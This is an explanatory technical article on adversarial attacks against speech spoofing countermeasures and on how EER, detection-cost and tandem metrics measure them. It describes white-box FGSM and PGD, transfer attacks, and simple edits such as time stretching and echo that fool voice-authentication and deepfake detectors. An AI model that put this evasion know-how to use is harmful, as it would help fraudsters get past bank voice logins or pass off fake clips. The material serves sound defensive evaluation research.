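# Adversarial attacks on speech spoofing countermeasures: how FGSM, PGD and black-box methods affect detector error rates

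## How a spoofing countermeasure works and what an attacker can change

A speech spoofing countermeasure is a model that scores a recording as genuine human speech or as a fake. Outside biometrics, this kind of model is usually called an audio deepfake detector. Researchers call genuine speech bona fide. Spoofed speech is synthesised from text, converted from another person's voice, or replayed from an old recording. Operators use these detectors to protect voice logins, verify media and catch call-centre fraud, according to *Proteus* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing.

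An adversarial attack makes a small, calculated change to the audio so that the detector gives the wrong answer. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification*, reported that nobody had studied countermeasures under such attacks. They rebuilt strong detectors from that year's public challenge and attacked them with two standard methods, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). Every model they built was vulnerable to an attacker with full access to the model.

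### From waveform to decision

A six-second recording at 16,000 samples a second is a list of 96,000 numbers. Many detectors take only a fixed length. The two reference detectors of ASVspoof 5, the 2024 edition of the main public challenge series, take four seconds, or 64,000 samples (Wang, Delgado et al., *ASVspoof 5*, 2024). The software typically crops longer recordings to that length and repeats shorter ones until they fill it, so a four-second detector would not use two seconds of the six-second recording.

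The countermeasure then converts the samples into features. *ASSERT* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2019) computes a log power spectrogram, a grid of the energy in each of 257 frequency bands at each moment, and cuts it into segments of 400 time steps. Other designs instead apply a bank of band-pass filters to the raw waveform as the network's first layer. Newer ones pass the waveform through a large speech model pretrained on unlabelled audio and use its internal representation, typically one list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds.

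A neural network maps the features to two outputs, bona fide and spoofed, from which the detector computes a single score s(x). Lai and colleagues used the log-probability of the bona fide class as the score and averaged the network's outputs over the segments. The operator picks a threshold τ, and the detector accepts the recording if s(x) is at least τ. A miss is a rejection of bona fide speech, and a false alarm is an acceptance of spoofed speech. Both error rates depend on τ, and the equal error rate (EER) is their value at the threshold where they are equal.

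A countermeasure computes its score from the audio samples using operations that are nearly all differentiable. An attacker who has the network's parameters can therefore compute the gradient, which measures how much the score would change for a tiny change in each input value. The perturbation budget ε limits the change to any one value. That value may be a waveform sample or a spectrogram cell, so ε values from the two kinds of experiment cannot be compared directly. An attacker who alters a spectrogram must also convert it back to audio before playing or uploading it, and the conversion may lose part of the change.

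### The detectors under attack

The light convolutional neural network (LCNN) usually takes spectrograms as input, or linear frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarise them compactly. Its distinctive layer compares pairs of channels and keeps the larger value, which halves the number of channels and is why the network is called "light", according to *Using Multi-Resolution Feature Maps with Convolutional Neural Networks for Anti-Spoofing in ASV* (2020). On synthesised and converted speech, *STC Antispoofing Systems for the ASVspoof2019 Challenge* (Lavrentyeva, Novoselov et al., 2019) reported an EER of 4.53% for a single LCNN and 1.84% for a combination of several systems.

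SENet, the squeeze-and-excitation network in Lai and colleagues' entry, adds a step that reweights the channels inside each block of a deep convolutional network. It made no errors on the development data, but its EER was 11.75% on the evaluation data, which contained unfamiliar spoofing methods. A detector can therefore have a high error rate before any adversarial attack, and that rate is the baseline for measuring the attack's effect.

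RawNet2 takes a waveform as input instead of a spectrogram. In *End-to-end anti-spoofing with RawNet2*, Tak, Patino and colleagues (2020) passed four seconds of waveform through a fixed filter bank, then through residual blocks (convolutional layers with shortcut connections) and a recurrent layer that condenses the whole utterance. They kept the filters fixed because learned ones overfitted to the six spoofing methods in the training data.

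AASIST starts from a RawNet2-style encoder and builds two graphs from its output, one with nodes for frequency regions and one with nodes for moments in time. Attention layers weigh the links within and between the graphs, so both kinds of evidence can affect the score. *AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) reports an EER of 0.83% with 297,000 parameters in the best of three training runs, and an average of 1.13%. Retraining an older model from different random starting points gave EERs between 1.19% and 2.06%, so a half-point gain reported after a defence retrains a detector could be due to chance.

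Detectors built on wav2vec 2.0 replace the filter bank with a pre-trained speech model. During pre-training, the model learns to identify hidden stretches of speech from their context, using only bona fide recordings. In *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022) put a version pre-trained on 128 languages in front of AASIST and tuned the two together on spoofed and bona fide speech. On telephone-quality test data, replacing the system's ordinary filter bank this way lowered the EER from 7.65% to 0.82%. WavLM, another pre-trained speech model, is used in the same way, and *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) cites two WavLM-based papers from the ASVspoof 5 workshop.

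Researchers still use these designs. *SpAArSIST* (2026) modifies AASIST as the back end of a self-supervised model, and *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses the original AASIST as an attack target.

### Voice login and deepfake screening

In voice authentication, the countermeasure works next to a speaker verification system, which checks whether the voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be. A verifier alone is poor at rejecting fakes. The ASVspoof 5 organisers' verifier had an EER of about 5% against other human speakers and much higher rates against spoofed speech. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of telephone banking, where an attacker can inject synthetic speech straight into the line and bypass the microphone. Researchers call this setting logical access. Replaying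 a recording to a fixed microphone, for example at a door, belongs to physical access.

An attacker on such a system must get past two models. A perturbation that raises the countermeasure's score is useless if the voice no longer matches the customer's. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that try to get past both by minimising a weighted sum of two losses, one for each model. The countermeasure's error rate alone therefore does not measure how often a whole login system would fail.

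Deepfake screening relies only on the countermeasure's score, because there is no claimed identity and no verifier, so the countermeasure's false alarms are also the system's. The attacker wants a clip in a public figure's voice to pass as real, perhaps to damage that person's reputation or to spread disinformation.

### The ASVspoof datasets

Most of the evidence comes from three editions of one challenge series. The table lists the sizes of their evaluation sets for synthesised and converted speech.

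| Evaluation set | Bona fide | Spoofed | Attack methods | Sound quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 logical access | 7,355 | 63,882 | 13 | Clean studio speech |
| ASVspoof 2021 logical access | 14,816 | 133,360 | The same 13 | Mostly sent over telephone or internet calls |
| ASVspoof 2021 deepfake | 14,869 | 519,059 | More than 100 | Mostly mp3, m4a or ogg compression |
| ASVspoof 5, detection alone | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 | Varied devices, with and without codecs |

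The 2019 data come from 107 English speakers recorded in a sound-treated room. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), in *ASVspoof 2019*, used six synthesis and conversion methods to make the training and development sets, and eleven others for the evaluation set to test entrants on unfamiliar fakes. The training set holds 2,580 bona fide and 22,800 spoofed recordings. The organisers released no new training data for 2021. Entrants trained on the clean 2019 recordings but were tested on speech affected by telephone transmission and compression (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *ASVspoof 2021*, 2022). A physical access task with replayed speech ran alongside.

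ASVspoof 5 changed both the speech data and the attacks. Its speech comes from more than 4,000 speakers recorded on many kinds of equipment. It has 32 attack methods: eight for training, eight for development and sixteen for evaluation. The people who contributed attacks could test their fake speech on stand-in detectors and adjust their synthesis systems in response, and seven of the sixteen evaluation attacks include an added adversarial filter. AASIST, trained on the new data, had an EER of 29.12%, and RawNet2 had an EER of 36.04%. Among entries allowed to use outside data and pre-trained models, the best had an EER of 2.59%.

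The 29.12% figure pools all sixteen attacks, and the organisers point to rougher source audio and better fakes, so it does not isolate the effect of adversarial attack. The stand-in detectors also included AASIST and RawNet2, trained on material from the same part of the corpus as the challenge's training set, so contributors had tuned their fakes against near-copies of the two baselines.

### Spoofs and perturbations

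An ordinary spoof imitates a voice. Das, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification*, call such attacks "non-proactive" because their makers optimise for something other than the detector's output. A speech synthesis engineer wants speech that sounds natural and closely resembles the target speaker, and its ability to get past a security system is a by-product.

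An adversarial perturbation targets the detector's score. The attacker starts with a finished recording x, often one that is already a spoof, and looks for a change δ that puts s(x + δ) on the wrong side of the threshold while no entry of δ exceeds ε. The voice and the words stay the same. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV*, concluded that a good countermeasure has to withstand both spoofing and adversarial attacks. A countermeasure that withstands one may still fail against the other, because training on more synthesisers teaches a network about more synthesis artefacts, and a perturbation need not resemble any of them.

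Adversarial attacks are not sharply separated from ordinary spoofing and audio processing. Some ASVspoof 5 contributors tuned their synthesisers against detectors, so they were using a detector's score even when they made spoofs without an adversarial filter. *Proteus* reports that time stretching, echo and added noise reliably fool both commercial and academic detectors. These changes need no gradient, and some of them routinely occur in genuine recordings.

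### What the attacker knows

Attack papers sort attackers by their access to the target detector, but they do not agree on the labels.

| The attacker has | The attack can | Kamel and colleagues | Das and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | Compute the best direction of change | White-box | White-box |
| Scores | Query repeatedly and follow the score | Grey-box | Black-box |
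| Accept or reject decisions | Query repeatedly and feel out the boundary | Black-box | Black-box |
| No response from the target | Prepare audio on another detector | Black-box | Attack through a proxy |

Das and colleagues reserve "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the features but not the model, so the term has two meanings. Here, white-box means that the attacker can see the target's parameters and gradients, and black-box covers all other cases, with the available feedback stated each time. A surrogate model is the detector on which a black-box attacker prepares the audio, and transfer is the effect of that audio on the real target.

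An attacker can get white-box access to a speech detector if its operator deploys a public checkpoint unchanged, because the attacker can download the same parameters. The AASIST checkpoint in the purification study above is public. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark for image detectors, calls white-box access largely unrealistic because deployed models rarely expose their internals. It also regards mass querying as often infeasible, which leaves transfer as the realistic threat. Public checkpoints weaken this argument for speech. For a private detector, white-box results are best taken as an upper bound on an attack's effect.

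Attackers who are said to know nothing about the target also differ in how much they actually know. In *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), a study of fake singing, the attacker receives no scores or decisions from the target and works with surrogates that are not replicas of it. In a laboratory test where the surrogate and target share a training set, the attacker in effect knows a good deal about the target. Kamel and colleagues list overlapping training data and similar architectures among the factors that help attacks transfer.

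An attack's success also depends on how the audio reaches the detector. A file submitted directly keeps every sample the attacker chose, but playing it through a loudspeaker adds room echo and noise. Kamel and colleagues found that perturbations that work with full model access often fail after playback.

### Which recordings the attacker changes

A fraudster can alter the fake audio but not the genuine calls of a bank's other customers, so an experiment that models this attacker perturbs only spoofed recordings. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* goes further and attacks only fakes that the target detector already catches, so each success is an error the detector did not make before the attack. *MixedTruth* (2026) likewise counts an attack on an ordinary two-class detector as successful when the detector labels synthetic audio as real.

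An experiment can instead perturb the entire test set, pushing spoofed recordings towards acceptance and bona fide ones towards rejection. An attacker might want a bona fide recording rejected so that a screening service flags a genuine clip as fake, or to lock a customer out. But this attack has a different victim from one that gets a spoofed recording accepted, and one person seldom has both the motive and the access to do both at once.

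The choice has a large effect on the EER. Suppose, for illustration, that bona fide and spoofed scores each follow a bell curve of the same width, with averages four standard deviations apart. The EER is then 2.3%. Now give the attacker the power to move any recording's score by two standard deviations:

- If only spoofed recordings move, the gap between the averages shrinks from four to two, and the EER rises to 15.9%.
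- If both classes move towards each other, the gap closes completely, and the EER is 50%, no better than a coin toss.

A shift of three standard deviations gives figures of 30.9% and 84.1%. An EER above 50% means the detector usually ranks the two classes in the wrong order.

The attack on each recording is equally strong in both columns of that comparison, so an attack reported at 84% is not necessarily better than one reported at 31%. When only spoofed audio changes, the miss rate at any fixed threshold stays the same and only false alarms increase. When both classes change, part of the rise in errors comes from the detector rejecting more genuine speakers, and a bank worried about fraud would have to subtract that part before using the number.

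## What equal error rate and detection cost show when a detector is attacked

After an adversarial attack, an experimenter has to summarize thousands of changed scores in a few numbers. Some metrics use a decision threshold that the experimenter picks after the attack, knowing which recordings are fake, while others keep the threshold that an operator would have set beforehand. The equal error rate (EER) uses a threshold picked afterward, so an attack that makes a deployed detector accept half of all fakes may raise the EER to only 19%.

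### Error rates and ranking

At a threshold τ, the two error rates are simple counts:

Pmiss(τ) = share of bona fide recordings with s(x) < τ

Pfa(τ) = share of spoofed recordings with s(x) ≥ τ

Raising τ increases misses and reduces false alarms. In a finite test set both rates move in steps, so they may never be exactly equal, as the EER requires. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) therefore takes the threshold τ* at which they are closest and averages them:

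EER = (Pmiss(τ*) + Pfa(τ*)) / 2

Papers use different names for the same errors. That paper treats spoofed speech as the positive class, so its "false positive" is a rejected bona fide recording, which ASVspoof calls a miss.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of bona fide recordings accepted, 1 − Pmiss, against Pfa for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a random bona fide recording scores higher than a random spoofed one, with ties counting half:

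AUC = P(s_bona > s_spoof) + ½ · P(s_bona = s_spoof)

Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

EER and AUC depend only on the order of the scores. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, prove that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores can change the EER. For example, doubling every score and adding three keeps the recordings in the same order, so for every old threshold there is a new one that accepts the same recordings. If a change to the audio raised every score by the same amount, the EER would stay the same, but a detector with a fixed threshold would accept more spoofed recordings. An attack on spoofed speech alone does change the order, so the EER reflects part of its effect.

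### Detection cost and calibration

The EER gives equal weight to a percentage point of misses and a percentage point of false alarms. A detection cost function (DCF) replaces this with explicit prices. Let Cmiss be the cost of rejecting a bona fide recording, Cfa the cost of accepting a spoofed one, and π the share of recordings assumed to be spoofed. The expected cost per recording is Cmiss · (1 − π) · Pmiss + Cfa · π · Pfa. Dividing by Cfa · π gives the form used in ASVspoof 5:

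DCF(τ) = β · Pmiss(τ) + Pfa(τ), where β = Cmiss · (1 − π) / (Cfa · π)

The organisers set the cost of rejecting a genuine recording (a miss) at 1, the cost of accepting a fake (a false alarm) at 10, and the spoof share at 0.05, so β = 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Because genuine recordings are nineteen times as common as fakes at that share, a percentage point of misses adds nearly twice as much to the detection cost as a percentage point of false alarms.

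The minimum cost, minDCF, is the lowest value of DCF(τ) over all thresholds τ. Finding it requires the true labels of the test recordings. A threshold that accepts every recording gives no misses and a false alarm rate of 1, so its cost is 1 and minDCF cannot exceed 1.

The actual cost, actDCF, is the DCF at a threshold fixed in advance:

actDCF = DCF(−log β)

With β = 1.9 and natural logarithms, the threshold is −0.64. This is the logarithm of 1/β, because accepting a recording minimizes expected cost when its score is at least 1/β times as likely for bona fide speech as for spoofed speech. The threshold is therefore correct only if the detector's score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the evidence's likelihood under "bona fide" divided by its likelihood under "spoofed". Such scores are called calibrated.

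A further metric, Cllr, measures the quality of scores as log-likelihood ratios without committing to one threshold:

Cllr = ½ · [mean of log₂(1 + e^(−s)) over bona fide recordings + mean of log₂(1 + e^s) over spoofed recordings]

A score of zero carries no information and adds one bit to Cllr. A confident correct score adds almost nothing, but a confident wrong score adds several bits, so Cllr has no upper limit. In their 2026 evaluation of ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues class a system with a Cllr of one bit or more as no better than a coin toss.

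Reporting minDCF alongside actDCF separates two properties that actDCF alone combines. Discrimination is how well the scores separate the classes, and minDCF measures it. Calibration determines whether a threshold computed in advance falls in the right place, and the gap between actDCF and minDCF shows how much a misplaced threshold raises actDCF. A simple formula applied to the scores is often enough to correct poor calibration, but poor discrimination may require a new model.

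### One attack measured several ways

The earlier bell-curve model also shows how the other metrics respond to an attack. Here, bona fide and spoofed scores each have a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 3.5 apart, so the EER is 4%, at a threshold halfway between the averages. The attacker perturbs every spoofed recording to raise its score by a fixed amount and leaves bona fide speech unchanged. For actDCF and Cllr, the operator has calibrated the scores correctly on unattacked speech, which here means subtracting the halfway point from each score and multiplying the result by 3.5.

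| Rise in spoof scores | EER | AUC | False alarms at the old EER threshold | minDCF | actDCF | Cllr (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.993 | 4% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 1.75 | 19% | 0.892 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| 3.5 | 50% | 0.500 | 96% | 1.00 | 1.02 | 4.6 |
| 5.25 | 81% | 0.108 | Nearly 100% | 1.00 | 1.05 | 8.9 |

When the attack raises fake scores by 1.75, the average fake scores exactly at the old threshold, and the deployed detector accepts half of the fakes. The EER is only 19% because it is computed at a new threshold, 0.875 higher than the old one, where the error rates for genuine and fake speech are equal, even though the attack changed only the fakes. To use that threshold, an operator would have to notice the attack, measure it and then reject 19% of genuine speakers instead of 4%.

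If an attack raises spoof scores and leaves bona fide scores unchanged, the new EER is never higher than the false alarm rate at the old EER threshold, whatever the shape of the score distributions. After the attack, false alarms exceed misses at the old threshold, so the two rates must be equal at a higher threshold, where the false alarm rate is lower.

With a stricter threshold, the false alarm rate under attack can instead be lower than the EER. Suppose an operator sets the threshold to accept only 0.1% of unattacked fakes, which also rejects 34% of genuine speech. The same rise of 1.75 then brings the false alarm rate to 9%, below the EER of 19%. Converting an EER into a false alarm rate therefore requires knowing the operator's threshold.

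minDCF has a different weakness. It reaches 1 when the attacked fakes have the same scores as genuine speech, and it stays there however much further the attacker goes. The EER continues to 81%, because most fakes now outrank most genuine recordings. The 2019 challenge produced a real case without any adversarial attack. Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019), in the paper on that challenge's results, list one entry with an EER of 92.36% and another with 49.60%. Both have a minimum tandem cost, a relative of minDCF, of exactly 1.0000. The second entry's scores were close to random, while the first entry's were mostly in reverse order and would have given an EER of 7.64% with the sign flipped.

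White-box PGD attacks also push EERs above 50%, where minDCF would show no difference between a moderately strong attack and an overwhelming one. Flipping the sign of the detector's scores would help only if every fake carried the perturbation, because the flipped detector would accept ordinary spoofs.

actDCF can pass 1, but only slightly in this example. Bona fide scores have not moved, so the miss rate stays at 2.7%, and the cost cannot exceed 1 + 1.9 × 0.027 = 1.05. If the attacker perturbed bona fide speech as well, the ceiling would be 2.9. Cllr nearly doubles between the last two rows, although the share of fakes accepted has hardly any room left to grow. It rises because the detector's wrong scores become more extreme, and that matters to a forensic examiner who reports the strength of evidence more than to a bank that only accepts or rejects.

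The false alarm rate at the old threshold most directly measures what a deployed detector would let through. It equals the attack success rate when the attacker perturbs all the fakes. The success rate changes a little if the experimenter attacks only fakes that the detector caught before. In the second row, 4 of every 100 fakes were already getting through, and the attack succeeds on 46 of the remaining 96, or 48%.

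### Thresholds set in advance on real speech

Zhou and Wang measured the same kind of gap on real recordings, without an attacker. They used a public detector that combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, trained on the 2019 logical access data, and fixed its threshold at the EER point on 2019 evaluation speech, where the EER was 0.21%. They then ran it unchanged on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake clips of public figures. At the fixed threshold, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech and accepted 0.3% of the fakes, although its EER of 11.2% on this collection would suggest a weakened but usable detector. On a sample of the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake data, the EER was 7.92%, and the detector rejected 33.9% of genuine speech.

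The errors in these tests were misses (genuine speech rejected), whereas an attacker who perturbs fakes causes false alarms (fakes accepted). An attack experiment on unfamiliar audio therefore needs an unattacked baseline at the same fixed threshold. On In-the-Wild, the detector's scores were so low overall that an attacker would have to raise a fake's score substantially to reach the threshold. A low attack success rate there would partly reflect these low scores, which also led the detector to reject most genuine speakers.

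Zhou and Wang tested seven ways to correct the threshold using incoming audio, without knowing which recordings were fake. The correction that helped most on In-the-Wild treated the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, then refitted the threshold. Misses fell from 78.7% to 47.3%, while the EER stayed at 11.18%, as their proof requires. On the 2021 sample, 96% of the recordings were fake, so both quarters consisted mostly of fakes, and the refitted detector accepted every recording. None of the seven corrections improved results on both datasets. An operator under attack would face the same difficulty, because the attacker can influence both the scores and the share of fakes in the traffic.

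Some evaluators no longer use the EER as their main metric. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for benchmarking audio deepfake detectors, reports accuracy at a single threshold, on the grounds that a deployed system needs one threshold for all conditions. This deals with the threshold problem, but accuracy also depends on the mix of recordings. On Zhou and Wang's 2021 sample, the detector that rejected a third of genuine speech would have an accuracy of about 98.5%, because so little of the sample was genuine. Zhou and Wang recommend reporting the EER alongside either the miss and false alarm rates at the transferred threshold or the average of those two rates, which they call the half total error rate.

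The EER does have a practical meaning for a well-calibrated detector. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, show that if the scores are perfectly calibrated and the operator uses the threshold that minimises errors, then:

overall error rate ≤ min(π, 1 − π, EER)

Here π is the true share of one class. According to the paper, the error rate under the best threshold for each π has a single peak as π varies, and its value there is the EER. The EER is therefore the highest error rate that any mix of recordings can produce when the threshold is the best one for that mix. The paper concerns speaker verification, but the result holds for any two-class detector.

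The guarantee no longer holds when calibration fails. Brümmer and colleagues tested one speaker verifier on very clean speech, where its EER was about 0.1%. These unfamiliar conditions had spoiled its calibration, and its actual error rate rose far above the bound. An adversarial attack causes the same failure deliberately. In the bell-curve model, with 5% of recordings spoofed and equal costs for both errors, the error-minimising threshold gives an overall error rate of 1.4% before the attack. After the largest attack the rate is 5.5%, which is above the 5% bound. The detector now accepts practically every fake, but the overall rate stays low because only 5% of the recordings are spoofed.

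A common alternative is to fix the false alarm rate. An operator collects fakes and sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of them get through. Brümmer and colleagues object that this rate is guaranteed only for the recordings used to set the threshold. Attackers create new recordings, so a specification of "1% false alarms" doesn't limit the share of adversarial recordings that get through.

### From EER to cost in ASVspoof

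The 2015 and 2017 ASVspoof challenges ranked countermeasures by EER, partly so that researchers with no background in speaker verification could take part. The 2019 edition made a tandem cost the main metric and kept the EER as a secondary one. The organisers thought the EER might suit fake audio detection better, since that involves no verifier. ASVspoof 5 then replaced the EER with minDCF for stand-alone detection. Wang and colleagues, in the 2026 evaluation, say this was because operators must set thresholds in advance and because the two kinds of error do not matter equally. minDCF addresses only the second reason, since its threshold is still chosen using the true labels. The organisers also reported actDCF and Cllr, and they say calibration-sensitive metrics may become the main ones in future editions.

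The ASVspoof 5 results show how far the metrics can diverge. The table lists four entries to the stand-alone detection track that Wang and colleagues reported in their 2024 summary. Teams in the closed condition could train only on the challenge's data, while those in the open condition could also use outside data and pre-trained models.

| Entry | Condition | minDCF | actDCF | Cllr (bits) | EER |
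|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T32 | Closed | 0.2436 | 0.9956 | 0.9458 | 8.61% |
| T24 | Closed | 0.2975 | 0.2976 | 0.4182 | 10.43% |
| T45 | Open | 0.0750 | 1.0000 | 0.7923 | 2.59% |
| T27 | Open | 0.0937 | 0.1375 | 0.1927 | 3.42% |

T32 won the closed condition on minDCF and also had the lowest EER. But at the threshold the organisers had fixed, it was almost useless, with an actual detection cost within half a percent of the cost of accepting every recording. T24 separated genuine from spoofed speech less well, but the fixed threshold was almost optimal for its scores, and its actual cost was less than a third of T32's. A bank using the preset threshold would have been much better off with T24.

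The same thing happened in the open condition. T45's scores lay between 0 and 1, like probabilities, so they were all above the preset threshold of −0.64 and the detector accepted everything. Wang and colleagues later converted each score y to log(y / (1 − y)), which turns a probability into something close to a log-likelihood ratio, and the detection cost fell sharply. T27's team had calibrated its scores with logistic regression before submitting them.

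An actDCF near 1 may therefore have nothing to do with an attack. If a paper reports a high actDCF on attacked audio but not the value on clean audio, readers cannot tell whether the attack or the scale of the scores caused it. Conversions like the one for T45 keep the recordings in the same order, so they cannot improve minDCF or EER or undo an attack that has made fakes score above genuine speech.

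EER and minDCF can also rank detectors differently, even though both use the best threshold available. In the closed condition, T06 had a higher EER than T14 (28.41% against 25.32%) but a slightly lower minDCF (0.6598 against 0.6618). The EER describes one point on the trade-off between misses and false alarms. With β at 1.9, minDCF usually falls at a different point, where the detector rejects fewer genuine recordings.

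All of these figures pool the evaluation set's seven adversarially filtered attacks with its nine ordinary ones, which can conceal an effective attack. In the bell-curve model, suppose half the fakes are ordinary, with an EER of 4%, and the other half carry the perturbation that raises their scores by 3.5, with an EER of 50%. The EER for the whole set is then 33%, which doesn't match the EER of either half.

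### Cost when a speaker verifier follows the detector

In a voice login, a spoof that gets past the countermeasure must still fool the speaker verifier. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018) argued in *t-DCF* that a metric should account for this. The countermeasure may well miss a spoof that sounds natural but does not resemble the customer, though the verifier will reject it and the bank loses little. Missing a spoof that almost always fools the verifier is expensive for the bank.

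Their tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) adds up the cost of every way the combined system can fail. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, simplified it for the case where the verifier is fixed and only the countermeasure's threshold can move:

t-DCF(τ) = C₀ + C₁ · Pmiss(τ) + C₂ · Pfa(τ)

C₀ = π_tar · Cmiss · V_miss + π_non · Cfa · V_fa

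C₁ = π_tar · Cmiss − C₀

C₂ = π_spoof · Cfa,spoof · V_spoof

The three π values are the assumed shares of genuine customers, ordinary human impostors and spoofs. V_miss is the share of customers the verifier rejects, V_fa is the share of human impostors it accepts, and V_spoof is the share of spoofs it accepts.

- C₀ is the cost of the verifier's mistakes on human speakers, which remains even with a perfect countermeasure.
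- C₁ is the weight on the countermeasure's misses. The formula subtracts C₀ because a caller whom the countermeasure has already rejected never reaches the verifier, which then cannot make a mistake of its own.
- C₂ is the weight on the countermeasure's false alarms. It shrinks in proportion as the verifier stops more of the spoofs by itself.

Researchers usually divide the result by C₀ plus the smaller of C₁ and C₂, which is the cost of a countermeasure that either accepts everything or rejects everything, whichever is lower. The minimum normalised cost therefore cannot exceed 1, as with minDCF. For its original rankings, the 2019 challenge left out C₀ and used β · Pmiss + Pfa, which has the same form as the ordinary DCF but with β = C₁ / C₂. This β depends on the attack and grows as the verifier accepts fewer of the attack's spoofed utterances.

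Attack A17 in the 2019 data is a voice conversion system. It was the hardest attack in the set for countermeasures to detect, but it imitates voices poorly. The verifier's EER was 2.48% against human impostors, 3.92% against A17 and almost 65% against another attack, A16. For A17, β was about 26, so wrongly rejecting a percentage point of genuine recordings added about 26 times as much to the detection cost as accepting a percentage point of A17 fakes.

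Although A17 is such a weak attack, it has the highest t-DCF of all the 2019 logical access attacks. Nautsch and colleagues, in the later journal analysis of the challenge, report that even a perfect countermeasure would have a normalised t-DCF of 0.4218 on A17, compared with 0.0627 on all attacks pooled. The best entry had 0.4418 on A17 and 0.0692 on the pooled attacks.

The normalisation explains this. Kinnunen and colleagues set the costs at 1 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, and assumed that 5% of callers are spoofed and 1% of the rest are human impostors. Together with the published figures, these values imply that the verifier by itself accepted about 7% of A17 fakes and about 77% of all fakes. This gives the following unnormalised costs.

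| Countermeasure | Cost, A17 only | Cost, all attacks pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0.061 | 0.41 |
| Best 2019 entry | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| Perfect | 0.026 | 0.026 |

A17 does very little damage even without a countermeasure, so a countermeasure can prevent very little. The high normalised figure means that most of the small remaining cost comes from the verifier's own errors. Ranking attacks by normalised t-DCF can therefore misrepresent which are more dangerous. The values are better suited to comparing countermeasures on the same attack.

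The same arithmetic applies to adversarial perturbations. Suppose the verifier accepts 77% of an attacker's fakes, and a perturbation raises the countermeasure's false alarm rate from 5% to 100%. If the perturbation leaves the voice intact, the spoofing part of the cost, C₂ · Pfa, rises from 0.019 to 0.38. If it damages the voice so much that the verifier accepts only 7% of the fakes, the spoofing cost is 0.035. The countermeasure fails completely and would have the same EER in both cases, but the bank's losses differ by a factor of about eleven.

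This works only if the experimenter runs the attacked audio through the verifier. The ASVspoof organisers supply verifier results for the original spoofs, and a t-DCF computed from those results uses a C₂ that doesn't reflect the attack. It would give full weight to missed fakes that no longer sound like the customer, and it could understate an attack designed to fool the verifier as well.

The formula also multiplies the two systems' error rates as if they were independent. Kinnunen and colleagues accept that this may not hold when both systems score the same recording, but defend the assumption mainly on practical grounds, because it lets different parties measure the two systems separately. The assumption is less likely to hold for a perturbation optimised against both models than for ordinary spoofs. If the recordings that fool the countermeasure are also the ones most likely to fool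 the verifier, the product of the two rates underestimates the share of fakes that pass both systems. Counting those fakes directly avoids the problem.

Like minDCF, the published minimum t-DCF relies on a threshold chosen with the correct labels known. Kinnunen and colleagues tested the effect of setting the countermeasure's threshold on the 2019 development data instead. The t-DCF of the best logical access entry rose almost ninefold, from 0.0367 to 0.3260, and the runner-up's rose from 0.0785 to 0.4989. On replayed speech, the best entry's t-DCF barely changed, from 0.0715 to 0.0718. They suggest the difference arises because the logical access spoofs came from varied synthesis and conversion methods, while a single simulation procedure produced all the replay attacks. The best logical access entry's increase came from unfamiliar spoofs alone, with no adversarial changes to the waveforms.

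### Checking an EER against an AUC

When a paper reports both EER and AUC, readers can check one against the other without access to the scores. If the EER is e, the ROC curve passes through the point where Pfa = e and the share of bona fide recordings accepted is 1 − e, and it never falls as Pfa increases.

To the right of that point, the curve is at least 1 − e high over a width of 1 − e, so the area under it is at least (1 − e)². To the left, the curve is at most 1 − e high over a width of e, and to the right it is at most 1 high. The area is then at most e(1 − e) + (1 − e), which equals 1 − e². Together:

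(1 − EER)² ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − EER²

If the EER is 4%, the AUC must be between 0.922 and 0.998, and if the EER is 50%, the AUC must be between 0.25 and 0.75. A table row with an EER of 30% and an AUC of 0.95 must contain an error, or its two numbers must come from different recordings, because the AUC could be at most 0.91. These bounds hold for any shape of score distribution. They also hold for averages if both metrics are averaged over the same conditions with the same weights. Slight violations can come from rounding or from a small test set, where error rates change in steps.

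The check is loose, especially near an EER of 50%, where the permitted range is half the scale. It can expose an impossible pair of numbers, but a pair that passes may still be wrong. It also cannot detect a badly placed threshold, because both metrics depend only on how the detector ranks the recordings.

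## White-box attacks with FGSM and PGD

In the bell-curve examples above, the attacker could raise a fake's score by any chosen amount. An attacker who has the detector's parameters can use its gradient to do this. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step along the gradient, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many. Liu and colleagues tried both on three detectors in 2019, and PGD raised the best one's EER from 3.9% to 93.1%.

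### Maximising the loss within a budget

A loss function measures how badly a network's output fits the correct label. Training changes the network's parameters θ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to make the loss large:

maximise Loss(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

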